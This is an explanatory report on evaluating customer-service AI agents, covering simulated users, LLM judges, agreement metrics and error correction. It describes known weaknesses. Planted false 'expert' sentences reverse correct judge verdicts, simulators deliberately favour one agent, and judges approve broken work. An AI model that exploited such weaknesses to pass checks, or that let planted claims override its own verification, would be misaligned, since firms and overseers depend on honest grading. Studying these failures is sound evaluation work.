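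Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators put the agent in "easy mode" by volunteering information, staying polite and working around the agent's errors. This could plausibly explain the higher scores, but the study did not vary one behavior at a time, and the results for UserLM-8B don't fit the explanation well. This small model, trained specially to imitate users, gave away the most details in the table, yet the agent did worse with it than with people. The agent also did worse with the three other specialized models. The researchers attribute these lower scores to the models' difficulty in following complicated role-play instructions. UserLM-8B, for example, sometimes opened by introducing itself as a customer service agent. A simulator that lowers the agent's score is therefore not necessarily more realistic.

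The figures on changes of approach are the weakest evidence in the table. They come from matching phrases such as "on second thought" anywhere in a conversation, whether or not the agent had just made a mistake, so they are a poor measure of how customers respond to errors.

#### How far the 14-point gap can be trusted

The participants were playing customers, using a stranger's order details shown in a side panel. They may have misunderstood the task in ways that a customer with a real broken blender would not, which would lower the agent's score. But the researchers also used a language model to screen out conversations in which participants had not followed their instructions. This may have removed some of the most difficult customers, which would raise the score. The study does not show which effect is larger.

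The result also covers only one agent. Zhou and colleagues later reran five of the simulators with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent and found that their ranking by realism was largely unchanged. They did not include human users in this test, so the gap in success could be larger or smaller for another agent.

Finally, the study used the version of τ-bench with the faulty tasks that later audits found. Using the same tasks for people and simulators removes much of this problem, but probably not all of it, because the two may interpret a vague instruction differently, for example by choosing different credit cards.

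### One score for realism

To compare simulators, Zhou and colleagues combined six measures into a User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100:

Index = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6

D1 to D4 cover communication style, how the user gives out information, how it asks for and expresses clarity, and how it reacts when things go wrong. Each averages the scores for several countable behaviors. To score a behavior, the values for simulated and real users are compared by dividing twice the smaller value by their sum. For example, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of turns and people in 15.3%, so its politeness score is 2 × 15.3 / 64.3, or about 48 out of 100.

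Expected calibration error (ECE) compares the agent's success rate with simulated customers to its success rate with human customers. The researchers sorted tasks into five levels of difficulty, measured the gap between the two rates at each level, and averaged the gaps, weighting each by the number of tasks at that level. Eval measures how closely the simulator's answers to the survey match people's.

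The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 for realism, compared with 92.7 when separate groups of people were measured against one another in the same way. Using a stronger model didn't reliably help. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. Realism tended to rise with general ability only among the GPT models.

The parts of the index are more useful to a firm than the total. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a calibration error of 0.081, as low as the error between groups of people and lower than DeepSeek's 0.119. Its index was only 60.3 because its messages looked unlike human ones. Of the two, Claude 3.7 Sonnet looks like the better choice for an accurate success rate, and DeepSeek for realistic transcripts. However, a good match on success alone is an unreliable basis for testing future agents. A simulated user that reveals too much and also misstates some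 requests could produce the right average success rate with one agent and the wrong one with the next.

### When customers and the automatic check disagree

The survey asked participants whether the agent had completed their task. Their answers bore little relation to the results of τ-bench's automatic check. They said the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the runs that failed the check, and that it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of the runs that passed. If the 63.6% success rate covers all 495 conversations, about 180 runs failed the check and 315 passed, so users disagreed with it in about 231 conversations, or 47%.

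Neither customers' judgments nor the automatic check is a safe standard by itself. Customers can't see the database, and may be pleased with a refund that the policy forbids or that the agent promised but never issued. The automatic check can fail a good run because the answer key is wrong. It can also pass a run in which the agent correctly refused a request and the customer got nothing. The survey had a separate answer for requests blocked by policy, and 81% of the conversations given that answer passed the check. Firms need to check the records to find out whether the agent did the right thing, and to ask real customers how they felt about it.

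Simulated users are a poor substitute for real users when rating an agent. When GPT-5.1 filled in the user survey, it rated the agent's human-likeness higher than people did by 55% of the rating scale, and its overall performance higher by 18%. It was slightly stricter than people in judging whether the agent had completed the task.

### Which customers a simulator resembles

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) first varied only the model behind the simulated user, keeping GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's retail tasks. Over all 115 tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the simulated user, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A firm that upgraded its simulator between testing its current agent and testing the candidate could therefore mistake a nine-point difference caused by the simulator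 for an improvement in the agent.

The researchers then recruited people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 in most groups. Each person attempted four tasks from a set of 18. To choose the 18, the researchers had run every task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then picked three tasks at each success rate from 0 out of 5 to 5 out of 5.

The agent succeeded 50.0% of the time with the simulated user and 45.2% of the time with the US participants. These overall rates were close because errors in opposite directions canceled out. The gap at each level of difficulty averaged 15.1 points. On the hardest tasks, which the agent never completed with the simulated user, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks it completed 60% of the time with the simulated user, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people.

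The study's design probably exaggerates how much simulated users underestimate the agent on hard tasks. A simulated score of 0% can't be too high, and with five runs per task, some tasks get that score by chance. A task that the agent completes 30% of the time would still fail all five runs about 17% of the time (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). Chance is a less likely explanation for the overestimate on the moderate tasks. On further simulated runs, tasks that scored 60% should on average move toward the overall retail figure of about 68%, but with human users they scored 39%. Each level had only three tasks, though, so one unusual task could account for much of either result.

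The accuracy of the simulation also depended on the customer. These are the results for participants aged 18 to 34:

| Group, from smallest gap to largest | Average gap from simulation (points) | Agent's success with people |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

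The agent's success rate differed statistically significantly between the two American dialects, but not between countries. Across all ages, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants over 55, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the lower figure comes from only 22 people. Seshadri and colleagues recruited White participants for one dialect group and Black participants for the other, so other differences between the groups may contribute to the gap, even after adjustment for age, education and experience with AI.

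The average success rate with simulated users, 50.0%, almost exactly matches the rate with speakers of Standard American English. A firm that validated its simulator only with that group would think it accurate, but would overestimate success with speakers of African American Vernacular English by more than ten percentage points.

Simulated and human users also exposed different faults. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and decided who was responsible. With simulated users, they blamed the agent alone in 48.9% of failures and the user alone in 40.0%. With human users, they blamed the agent in 24.5% and the user in 62.2%. An engineering team that studies only simulated failures will see many cases of an agent mishandling a clear request, but fewer cases of an agent failing to notice that the user has misunderstood something or left out half of the request.

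#### How the two studies fit together

Both studies found that simulated users are too polite and that changing the simulator changes the agent's score. They seem to disagree about the direction of the error, since Zhou and colleagues found mostly inflated scores and Seshadri and colleagues found errors both ways. The choice of tasks probably explains much of this. In Seshadri and colleagues' four-country study, the agent had never completed one sixth of the tasks in simulation, so its simulated score on those tasks couldn't be too high. Zhou and colleagues used the whole benchmark and a stronger agent, so their study should have had a smaller share of such tasks.

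A firm therefore can't correct the score by subtracting a fixed amount. A 14-point correction would be wrong for a different agent, a harder set of tasks or a different group of customers. It also wouldn't show which tasks have inaccurate simulated results.

### Faults that realism scores miss

A simulator can also sound realistic and still be unfit for comparing agents. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested whether existing measures of realism can detect such problems. They took real sessions in which people worked with agents on websites, games, designs and similar projects, and replayed each session once with an ordinary simulated user and once with a deliberately faulty one. The ten faults included changing the user's goal, dropping requirements, stopping early, approving broken work and favoring one agent over the others. They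 counted a fault as detected if the faulty replays reliably scored lower on at least one measure in a set.

The measures from SimulatorArena and from SWE-Together, a coding benchmark, each detected six of the ten faults. Those from VISTA, a toolkit for simulating users, detected five. The behavioral part of the User-Sim Index detected none. All four missed the simulated user that favored one agent by excusing its errors, accepting imperfect work and giving it warmer feedback.

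Favoritism is especially damaging when a firm compares a candidate with the incumbent, because it raises only one of the two scores. Reading transcripts may not reveal it. Human raters who saw a normal and a favoring conversation side by side identified the faulty one 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Across all ten faults, their accuracy was 56%.

Comparing the simulator's ranking of agents with a ranking based on real users' reactions did reveal the favoritism. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues include this check in their set of measures, which detected all ten faults. The perfect result is less impressive because the same team chose the faults and designed the measures. They also instructed the simulator to favor certain agents, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary simulators play favorites. PayPal's tests with Gemini found no sign of favoritism.

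Some faults raised the realism scores. VISTA's measures almost always rated groups of replays higher when the simulated users approved broken work. The new measures had a similar weakness. The ordinary simulated users talked for longer than real ones, so making them leave early, before they checked the work, brought several of the averages closer to the human figures.

In the study, simulated users based on recent models also behaved unlike real users without any planted fault. One real user wanted a name, description, logo and banner for a YouTube channel. In two replays, one agent delivered the image files and the other delivered only text prompts for making them elsewhere. The simulated user called both results "perfect". Another simulated user, based on GPT-5.6 Terra, told the agent which line of code to fix, whereas the real user had only complained that the program wasn't updating.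 This simulator's messages contained code about three and a half times as often as real users' messages did.

The first problem affects a customer-service test less if the test grades by the state of the records. A simulated customer who thanks the agent for a refund that never happened won't make the run pass. But that customer also won't complain about the missing money, so the test won't show how the agent would have handled the complaint.

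### The case for simulated users

Simulated users cost much less than people and can be good enough to rank agents. In *SimulatorArena* (2025), Dou, Galley and colleagues collected 909 conversations between 107 people and nine AI assistants, covering mathematics tutoring and document writing. They had GPT-4o play the users and another model rate the assistants. When GPT-4o had a simple prompt, the automated ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for writing. The correlations rose to 0.77 and 0.70 when each simulated user had a detailed profile of a real person, including their knowledge, message length and feedback style. The automated evaluation cost less than 3% as much as the human evaluation.

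These correlations may be somewhat inflated. Dou and colleagues extracted each profile from a real conversation with an assistant, so the profile could reflect how well that assistant had performed. For example, a person who received poor explanations might be profiled as someone who struggles with the subject. The tasks were also quite unlike customer service, with no company policy to follow and no records to change.

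Zhou, Hsu and colleagues provide some independent support. They applied six simulators to 351 real sessions and compared the resulting rankings of nine agents with the ranking from real users. The SimulatorArena method came closest, with a Kendall correlation of 0.67. Nine agents form 36 pairs, so if there were no ties, the simulator ordered 30 pairs correctly and six incorrectly. The simulator that did best on their measures of realism reached only 0.44, or 26 pairs right and ten wrong. Realistic behavior and accurate rankings evidently need separate checks. Errors are presumably most likely between agents that perform almost equally well, and a release candidate is often only slightly better than the agent it would replace.

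Human ratings also vary from person to person. When two people in the SimulatorArena study worked on the same writing topic with the same assistant, their ratings of the interaction differed 78.5% of the time, and by more than one point out of ten 41.9% of the time. A comparison with only a few human testers can therefore be as misleading as a simulator.

### Why a persona is not a quick fix

Telling a simulated user to behave more like a person can make it a less accurate guide to the agent's success. Zhou, Sun and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini on only 50 tasks. Their prompt told it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. Polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on the same tasks. But uncertain turns rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and emotional turns became rarer. The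 index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

Seshadri and colleagues had mixed results with two simpler changes. Limiting polite expressions reduced the average gap by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and by 6.2 for Indian participants, but increased it by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated user a typical name and a city from the participant's country reduced the gap by 7.9 points for India, increased it by 8.6 for Kenya, and made almost no difference for Nigeria.

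Varied personas are still useful for finding weaknesses. PayPal's simulated confused and ambiguous customers test whether an agent can cope with missing information. If an agent fails whenever the customer is vague, the firm has found a weakness, even if the persona exaggerates. But it shouldn't average those runs into an estimate of production success unless it knows how many of its customers are that vague and has checked that the persona resembles them.

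### Building a simulated user and checking it

Meta's rules for its business agents are a good starting point because they put the customer's task ahead of the customer's style. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) requires the simulated user to express every intent, or thing the customer wants to get done, in the original conversation and to add none. Tone, wording and the order of requests come second, because even a fluent simulator can make a good agent look worse or a bad one look better if it changes the task.

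Suppose a firm is building a task from a real conversation about the broken blender. It could proceed as follows:

1. List what the customer wanted: a refund, and an answer on whether to send the blender back. The simulated user must raise both and nothing else. If it also asks for a discount in some runs, the agent faces a different task each time.
2. List the facts the customer knew, such as the order number and email address, and invent usable substitutes for any details that the firm has redacted. The simulated user may answer only from this list. If the agent asks for the blender's serial number and the list has none, the customer doesn't know it.
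3. Remove anything that came from the old agent. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues found a profile in which two speech models that the original agent had suggested became requirements of the user. A customer's annoyance with the old agent can slip in the same way, and the simulated user will then complain about the new agent whatever it does.
4. Have the simulated user raise one intent at a time and supply facts when the agent asks for them. Show it only the messages that a customer would see, and none of the agent's instructions, tool results or reasoning.
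5. Keep the customer's original wording where it still fits, and change as little as possible where the new agent has taken the conversation elsewhere.
6. End the conversation once the simulated user has covered all its intents.

Meta also uses simulated users that follow written instructions instead of an old conversation. These cover cases that may be missing from the firm's past conversations, such as spam, attempts to break into an account, unusual requests and anxious customers.

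A simulated customer that reveals facts only when asked would also be unrealistic, because real customers volunteer some details. In the 50-task persona experiment, people put 32% of their words into their first two turns, compared with 43% for the standard simulator. The firm can use its own transcripts to set how much the simulated customer volunteers, and let the opening message contain whatever the original customer put there.

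#### Meta's four criteria

Luo and Gao evaluate the simulated user separately from the agent, by four criteria:

- Intent consistency: the simulated user expresses every required intent and creates no others.
- Persona consistency: its questions, answers, tone and emotion fit the original conversation or the persona that the tester specified.
- Comprehensibility: its messages make sense and don't leak its instructions or reasoning.
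- Measurement stability: when the agent has not changed, repeated runs keep the same task and do not materially change the results.

Reviewers can check the first three by reading a sample of conversations alongside the task file. They should read passed runs as well as failed ones, because a simulated user that leaves out its second request makes the agent's job easier. For the fourth, the firm runs the incumbent several times and measures how much the score varies. Meta also asks people whether they prefer the simulated conversation to an exact replay of the old one. A conversation can sound more natural and still leave out a request, and Meta uses the answer only as a diagnostic.

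These checks establish that the simulated user did what its designers specified, not that customers behave that way. Luo and Gao acknowledge that their validation relies on internal benchmarks and samples of past traffic, and does not show that simulated users are equivalent to real people. Someone has to compare simulated users with real customers, just as Meta audits its judges against human labels.

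#### Comparing with a human sample

Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend testing broadly with simulators, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers each area of the service and includes both easy and hard ones. The firm should draw the participants from the groups it serves, including people who write in a different dialect or a second language. It should also keep separate sets of human conversations for improving the simulator and for checking it. Otherwise it may tune the simulator to match the quirks of a few testers.

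Human testers should try both the incumbent and the candidate, since a simulator's bias toward one agent can be detected only by comparing two. The firm can then check whether the human and simulated tests match on user behavior, each agent's success rate at each level of difficulty, and which agent performs better. Production transcripts can provide more evidence on user behavior, and Nubank has compared simulated conversations with real ones. But no such transcripts exist for a candidate that has not yet served customers.

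A small sample of human conversations can reveal only large errors in the simulator. If an agent succeeds in 64% of 50 independent human conversations, the 95% margin of error is about 13 points, which would barely distinguish Zhou, Sun and colleagues' figure for human users from their highest figure for simulated ones. With 200 conversations, the margin is just under seven points. If tests with people and with the simulator clearly rank agents in the same order but give different success rates, the firm can use the simulator to compare similar agents, but it should not use the simulated success rate to decide whether an agent meets a fixed threshold.

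## Checking that the judge grades correctly

A program can compare records, but many release criteria concern what the agent said or how it reached its result, and firms usually use a judge to grade those. To find out how often the judge is right, a firm has people label a sample of runs and compares the judge's verdicts with their labels. The simplest measure is the percentage of runs on which they agree, but it can be high even when the judge is useless.

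### Why agreement misleads when failures are rare

Suppose people have labeled 1,000 runs and found 50 failures. One judge passes every run, while a working judge catches 40 of the 50 failures but also flags 95 of the 950 good runs.

| Measure | Judge that passes everything | Working judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people | 95.0% | 89.5% |
| Sensitivity | 0% | 80% |
| Specificity | 100% | 90% |
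| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.39 |
| Net detection rate | 0 | 0.70 |

A firm that chose its judge by agreement rate would pick the one that never finds a failure. PayPal's 94.7% agreement on hallucinations has the same weakness, because hallucinations were rare in its runs.

The other measures are as follows:

- Sensitivity, or the true-positive rate, is the share of failed runs that the judge flags. "Positive" here means a failure.
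- Specificity is the share of good runs that the judge passes. The false-positive rate is one minus the specificity.
- Net detection rate is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. A perfect judge has a rate of 1, and a judge that flags good and failed runs equally often has a rate of 0. Statisticians call it Youden's J.
- Cohen's kappa is agreement adjusted for chance: κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). The working judge flags 13.5% of runs and people flag 5%, so they would agree on 82.9% by chance alone, which gives a kappa of 0.39.

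Kappa can reveal a judge that passes everything, but its value also depends on how common failures are. If half of the labeled runs were failures, the working judge would have a kappa of 0.70 without grading any better. A low kappa can therefore mean a poor judge or a set with few failures. Kappa also gives equal weight to the judge's grades and the people's, so it can't show which are right.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend choosing judges by net detection rate, the share of violations caught minus the share of acceptable responses wrongly flagged. This rate does not depend on how common violations are. In one of their examples, 83 of 1,000 responses broke a safety rule. The first judge caught 63 of them and raised 133 false alarms, while the second caught 47 and raised 69. The second judge had higher accuracy (90% versus 85%), but the first had a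 higher net detection rate (0.61 versus 0.49).

The net detection rate doesn't show which kind of error a judge makes. A judge that catches 70% of failures with no false alarms scores 0.70, and so does one that catches 95% with 25% false alarms. A firm worried about serious failures would want the second judge. The rate also doesn't show how much review work the flags will create. Only 40 of the working judge's 135 flags are real failures, so reviewers would spend most of their time on good runs. A firm should report sensitivity and specificity alongside the net detection rate.

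### From the measured failure rate to the true one

Let x be the agent's true failure rate, s the judge's sensitivity and f its false-positive rate. The judge flags a share s of the failed runs and a share f of the good ones, so the measured failure rate y is:

y = s·x + f·(1 − x) = f + (s − f)·x

The factor s − f is the net detection rate. If the judge makes errors at the same rates on two versions of an agent, subtracting one measured rate from the other cancels f and leaves the true difference multiplied by the net detection rate. The lenient grader in the earlier example, which shrank a ten-point gap to eight, had a net detection rate of 0.8.

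Solving for x gives the correction:

x = (y − f) / (s − f)

If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.65 and a false-positive rate of 0.10, its net detection rate is the difference, 0.55. With this judge, an incumbent that truly fails 12% of the time has a measured failure rate of 16.6%, and a candidate that truly fails 8% of the time has a measured failure rate of 14.4%. The measured improvement is 2.2 percentage points, which is 0.55 times the true improvement of 4 points.

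Dividing 2.2 by 0.55 restores the 4 points, but it also divides the random error by 0.55. A measured difference of 2.2 ± 2.0 points becomes 4.0 ± 3.6. This corrects the estimated size of the improvement but adds no evidence that the improvement is real. The variance grows by a factor of 1/0.55², or about 3.3, so the firm would need about 3.3 times as many runs to estimate the 4 points with a margin of ± 2.0.

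#### Uncertainty from the labeled sample

So far the example has treated s and f as known. In practice a firm estimates them from a limited number of human labels, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include that uncertainty. In the notation above, with n judged runs and a separate labeled sample of m₁ failed and m₀ good runs, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately:

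[ y(1 − y)/n + (1 − x)²·f(1 − f)/m₀ + x²·s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / (s − f)²

The terms inside the brackets come from the judged runs, uncertainty about false alarms, and uncertainty about missed failures. Suppose the firm judges 1,000 runs of the incumbent and labels another 200 chosen at random, 24 of which are failures. The corrected failure rate is 12%, with a 95% margin of error of 9.2 points. If s and f were known exactly, the margin would be 4.2 points.

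The firm could also ignore the judge and count the failures among the 200 labeled runs. That gives a failure rate of 12% with a margin of 4.5 points, about half as wide as the corrected score's margin. Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected score can be more precise than the labels alone. If the judge is equally accurate on good and failed runs, and the number of judged runs is unlimited, the net detection rate must be above about 0.71 for an agent that fails half the time and about 0.92 for one that fails 5% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on chatbot replies, was good enough.

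The paper also gives an example in which about 200 labels narrow the confidence interval to less than ten points. The example is a poor guide for planning because its corrected success rate is zero, and the half of the interval below zero is excluded.

A firm that already has labels can do better by starting from them and using the judge for a small adjustment:

x = failure rate in the labeled runs + λ × (judge's rate in the other runs − judge's rate in the labeled runs)

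This is a form of prediction-powered inference. The weight λ minimizes the variance and approaches zero when the judge is poor, so a poor judge has little effect on the estimate. In the example, the adjustment would reduce the margin from 4.5 points to about 4. A mediocre judge therefore adds little to an estimate of the absolute failure rate once a firm has 200 good labels. It can still help find runs that people should read and make early comparisons between versions that nobody has time to label.

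#### A separate check for each version

Measuring the judge's errors once and applying the same correction to every new version can make a better version look worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares two models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge, Mistral Large, had a net detection rate of only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. With one shared correction, Gemma appeared to be 33 points worse, and the whole confidence interval for the difference was below zero.

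Measuring the judge's accuracy separately on each model and applying the same formula gave an interval from −64 to +53 points, too wide to show which model was better. The method that starts from the labels correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimate of a 14.9-point lead was too large.

On mathematics questions, the judge's two rates were closer, at 0.40 and 0.52, and the gap could have been due to chance. The shared correction still put Gemma significantly behind, by 8.9 points, although the models were almost equally accurate. These were exam questions rather than conversations with an agent, but a candidate built on a new model may also write differently enough to change the judge's error rates. A firm therefore needs labeled runs from both the incumbent and the candidate before it corrects a comparison.

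### Meta's separate judges and repeated audits

Luo and Gao describe how Meta grades agents that answer customers on behalf of businesses. A promise to ship within three days may be true for one shop and made up for another, so the judges need each business's own facts. Meta gives every criterion a separate judge, which returns yes or no with reasons. All the judges use the same store of evidence, so two of them can't grade the same conversation against different price lists.

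Fixed rules then combine the verdicts, after first dealing with unclear requests and spam. For each remaining conversation, they use the verdicts on the agent's conduct, the business's data and the outcome to assign one of seven end states, which separate agent faults from missing business data. Suppose a customer asks whether the blender's jug is dishwasher-safe. Meta has to fix the agent if it gets the answer wrong when the product page has it, but can only ask the business for the answer if the business never supplied it.

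Meta repeatedly compared the combined verdicts with independently reviewed human labels on live traffic. These are the net detection rates:

| Audit | Agent faults | Missing business data |
|---|---|---|
| First | −0.022 | 0.299 |
| Second | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Third | 0.33 | 0.518 |
| Last reported | 0.550 | 0.686 |
| Human comparison, last audit | 0.611 | 0.553 |

The judges had been in production for more than a year before the first audit found that they were no better than chance at detecting agent faults. Each judge's measures had looked acceptable, and the people working alongside the judges had compensated for the problem.

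The combination rules may explain part of this. Meta records an agent fault if any one of several judges reports a problem, so their false alarms accumulate. If ten judges each independently flagged 5% of good conversations by mistake, the combined verdict would be wrong for about 40% of good conversations. A firm therefore has to audit the final verdict as well as the individual judges.

By the last audit, the judges did better than the human comparison on missing data and worse on agent faults. Luo and Gao give no confidence intervals, so neither difference is certain. They also compared ways of grading whether one agent had completed its task. The judge was right 75.6% of the time, people were right 67.9% of the time, and a combined process, in which a stronger reviewer settles disagreements, was right 82.1% of the time. These percentages fit a sample of 78 conversations, and on those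 counts the net detection rate would be about 0.40 for the judge, 0.38 for people and 0.62 for the combination. The judge and the people would then be almost equally informative, even though the judge was about eight points more accurate.

Scores for one agent rose for four and a half months but were flat for the next ten weeks, and the judge lost 0.07 of its gain on missing data. The study had no control group, and Meta revised its guidelines, released new judges, retrained reviewers and changed the audit samples during the months of improvement, so it is unclear which change helped. Still, the study shows that a firm can use a judge for more than a year without noticing that one of its main measures contains no information.

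### Nubank's judges and agreement between models

*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank Nubank built judges for an agent that handles questions about card deliveries. Three operations analysts labeled each conversation and explained their decisions, and the majority label became the reference. The team then improved the judge's instructions with GEPA, which uses a stronger model to analyze the judge's mistakes and propose new wording. The table gives the accuracy on conversations held back for testing.

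| Criterion | Always guessing the commoner label | Handwritten instructions | Optimized instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to reissue a card | 51.1% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Verifying the customer's input | 77.8% | 68.9% | 88.9% |
| Checking delivery data | 56.6% | 58.1% | 73.0% |
| Conciseness | 51.1% | 74.0% | 76.9% |

Optimization helped on every criterion, and on input verification the handwritten instructions had been worse than guessing. But that criterion had only 90 labeled conversations, 30% of them reserved for testing, so the 88.9% accuracy means 24 correct out of 27, compared with 21 for guessing. Gupta and colleagues give a margin of ± 0.00, which covers only variation between repeated runs on the same conversations. For new conversations, a 95% interval would run from about 72% to 96%.

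The judge for delivery data was also very consistent, with accuracy varying by less than a point over five repeats, but it was wrong on 27% of conversations. If its errors were spread evenly over both labels, its net detection rate was about 0.46, so a true 4-point improvement would appear as 1.8 points.

The team also measured how well seven models agreed when given the same instructions. After optimization, the kappa between GPT-5 and o3 was 0.950 on card reissues, and the kappa between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini rose from 0 to 0.745. This is good evidence that the new instructions were clearer, but it doesn't show that the models applied them correctly. On the same criterion, the GPT-4.1-mini judge still disagreed with the analysts 18% of the time. The paper doesn't report how well the models agreed on delivery data, so we don't know whether they shared the errors there.

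Other research suggests that models often share their errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave several judges the same criteria for essays, chatbot replies and other texts. On all seven sets with graded scales, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. One of the judges, Jev, is a classifier that returns only probabilities. When Jev was most confident and wrong, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated its answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. Mistakes in the human labels could explain part of this, and none of the texts came from tool-using agents.

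Shared errors also limit how much a firm gains from having several judges vote. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimates that votes correlate at 0.94 to 0.97 in juries of Qwen3 models and at 0.66 to 0.71 in juries of MiniMax models. At a correlation of 0.7, five votes carry about as much information as 1.3 independent ones. A firm therefore can't replace human labels with agreement among models, even five of them.

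### Errors in the human labels

Human labels also contain errors, and a few errors can make a good judge look poor when failures are rare. In the earlier example of 1,000 runs with 50 true failures, suppose reviewers miss 10 of the failures and wrongly fail 2% of the good runs, or 19 runs. They would mark 59 runs as failures, and 40 of those would be correct. A perfect judge would flag only 68% of the runs that reviewers marked as failures and 1% of those they passed, so its measured net detection rate would be 0.67 instead of 1.

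Real reviewers can be much worse than that. At Meta, reviewers for one product found only 24% of cases where business data was missing, but 81% after an investigation. On another product, the share of failed conversations that reviewers detected rose from 58% to 80%. Meta tests its reviewers every two weeks on conversations with settled labels, and has reassigned people more than 70 times as a result.

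Reference answers written by specialists can also be wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished physics problems contributed by researchers in each field. Several of GPT-6 Astra's answers were at first marked wrong. When the contributors rechecked, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and in every such case Astra's answer matched the corrected solution. Its final score was 49 out of 50. As agents improve, errors in the reference answers account for a larger share of apparent failures, so a firm should recheck the reference before counting a strong agent's answer as wrong.

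Rechecking only disagreements also misses any mistake that the judge and the reviewer share. At Meta, the reviewer labels each conversation without seeing the judge's verdict, so the verdict can't influence the label. If the two agree, their answer stands, but if they disagree, a stronger reviewer sees both labels and the judge's reasoning. Senior annotators then audit a sample of the decisions. A firm with a similar process should include agreements in the audit, especially agreed passes, because a shared mistake there would let a fault through.

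### Known biases in grading trajectories

A judge can also have a respectable sensitivity without being able to tell faulty runs from correct ones. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated refund desk and changed correct runs one step at a time. In 200 of the faulty runs, the change left the agent's final reply unaltered. For example, the agent might have issued the refund without checking whether the customer was eligible. A judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these runs, depending on the fault. It flagged the original correct runs just as often, so its net detection was zero.

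The same model flagged all 200 faults when it saw every step and had instructions to check each one. It raised no false alarms in 100 correct runs, but 100 runs is a small sample for a release decision. If 5% of runs were faulty, and the true false-alarm rate were at the top of its confidence interval, only 55% of the flags would be real faults. The judge was poor at checking the reply itself. Mohammadi added one of four invented promises to the agent's final reply. The judge always caught one of them, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs. These results come from small models running on a single computer. A leading model would probably do better, but no model can find a skipped check if the firm shows it only the reply.

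*BabelJudge* (2026) lists further biases that appear when a judge compares two trajectories. The judge may prefer the longer one even if the extra steps are useless, overlook a call to a tool that doesn't exist, or miss a wrong value passed to a real tool. The order in which the two are presented can also affect the verdict. In *When the Judge Changes*, a strong model reversed 14.7% of its verdicts on pairs of text answers when their order was swapped, and the smallest model reversed 32%. Grading each trajectory separately avoids this order effect. A firm that needs direct comparisons can run each one in both orders.

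#### Leniency

Judges often approve answers they should reject. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) calls this agreeableness bias and reports that judges recognize good answers well but bad ones poorly, and that ordinary majority voting does not fix the problem. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites research on this bias in which judges recognized fewer than 25% of bad outputs.

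Better judge design seems to help considerably. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built a judge for agents that operate websites. It passed between 1% and 8% of failed runs, while two older judges passed at least 45% and 22%. It agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. The three judges ran on different models, so the comparison alone doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the design.

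Several of its design choices would also suit customer service:

- One model call writes the grading criteria from the task alone, before any model sees what the agent did. Otherwise the criteria tend to fit the agent's behavior.
- The criteria include nothing that the task did not ask for, and they do not overlap, so one early mistake costs the agent points only once.
- The judge grades conduct and outcome separately. An agent that handles everything correctly but finds the product out of stock gets full marks for conduct and fails on outcome.
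- A separate pass looks for actions nobody requested, such as adding a warranty to an order.

Rosset and colleagues attribute about half of the improvement in agreement to the criteria.

#### Confirmation bias

A judge with tools to check the facts can still be swayed by someone else's opinion. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files. They added one false sentence to the judge's instructions, saying that an expert had already reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict. This reversed up to 40% of the judge's correct verdicts, depending on the model and the tasks. In one run, the judge's checks showed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly, but it followed the supposed expert's verdict and marked the run as a failure. Even a vague remark from someone who had only skimmed the run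 reversed about one correct verdict in ten.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 usually did the checking. In 67% to 75% of their harmful reversals, they reached the right conclusion and then abandoned it. False claims of failure did more damage than false claims of success on four of the five sets of tasks, so this bias can lead a firm to reject good candidates as well as approve bad ones.

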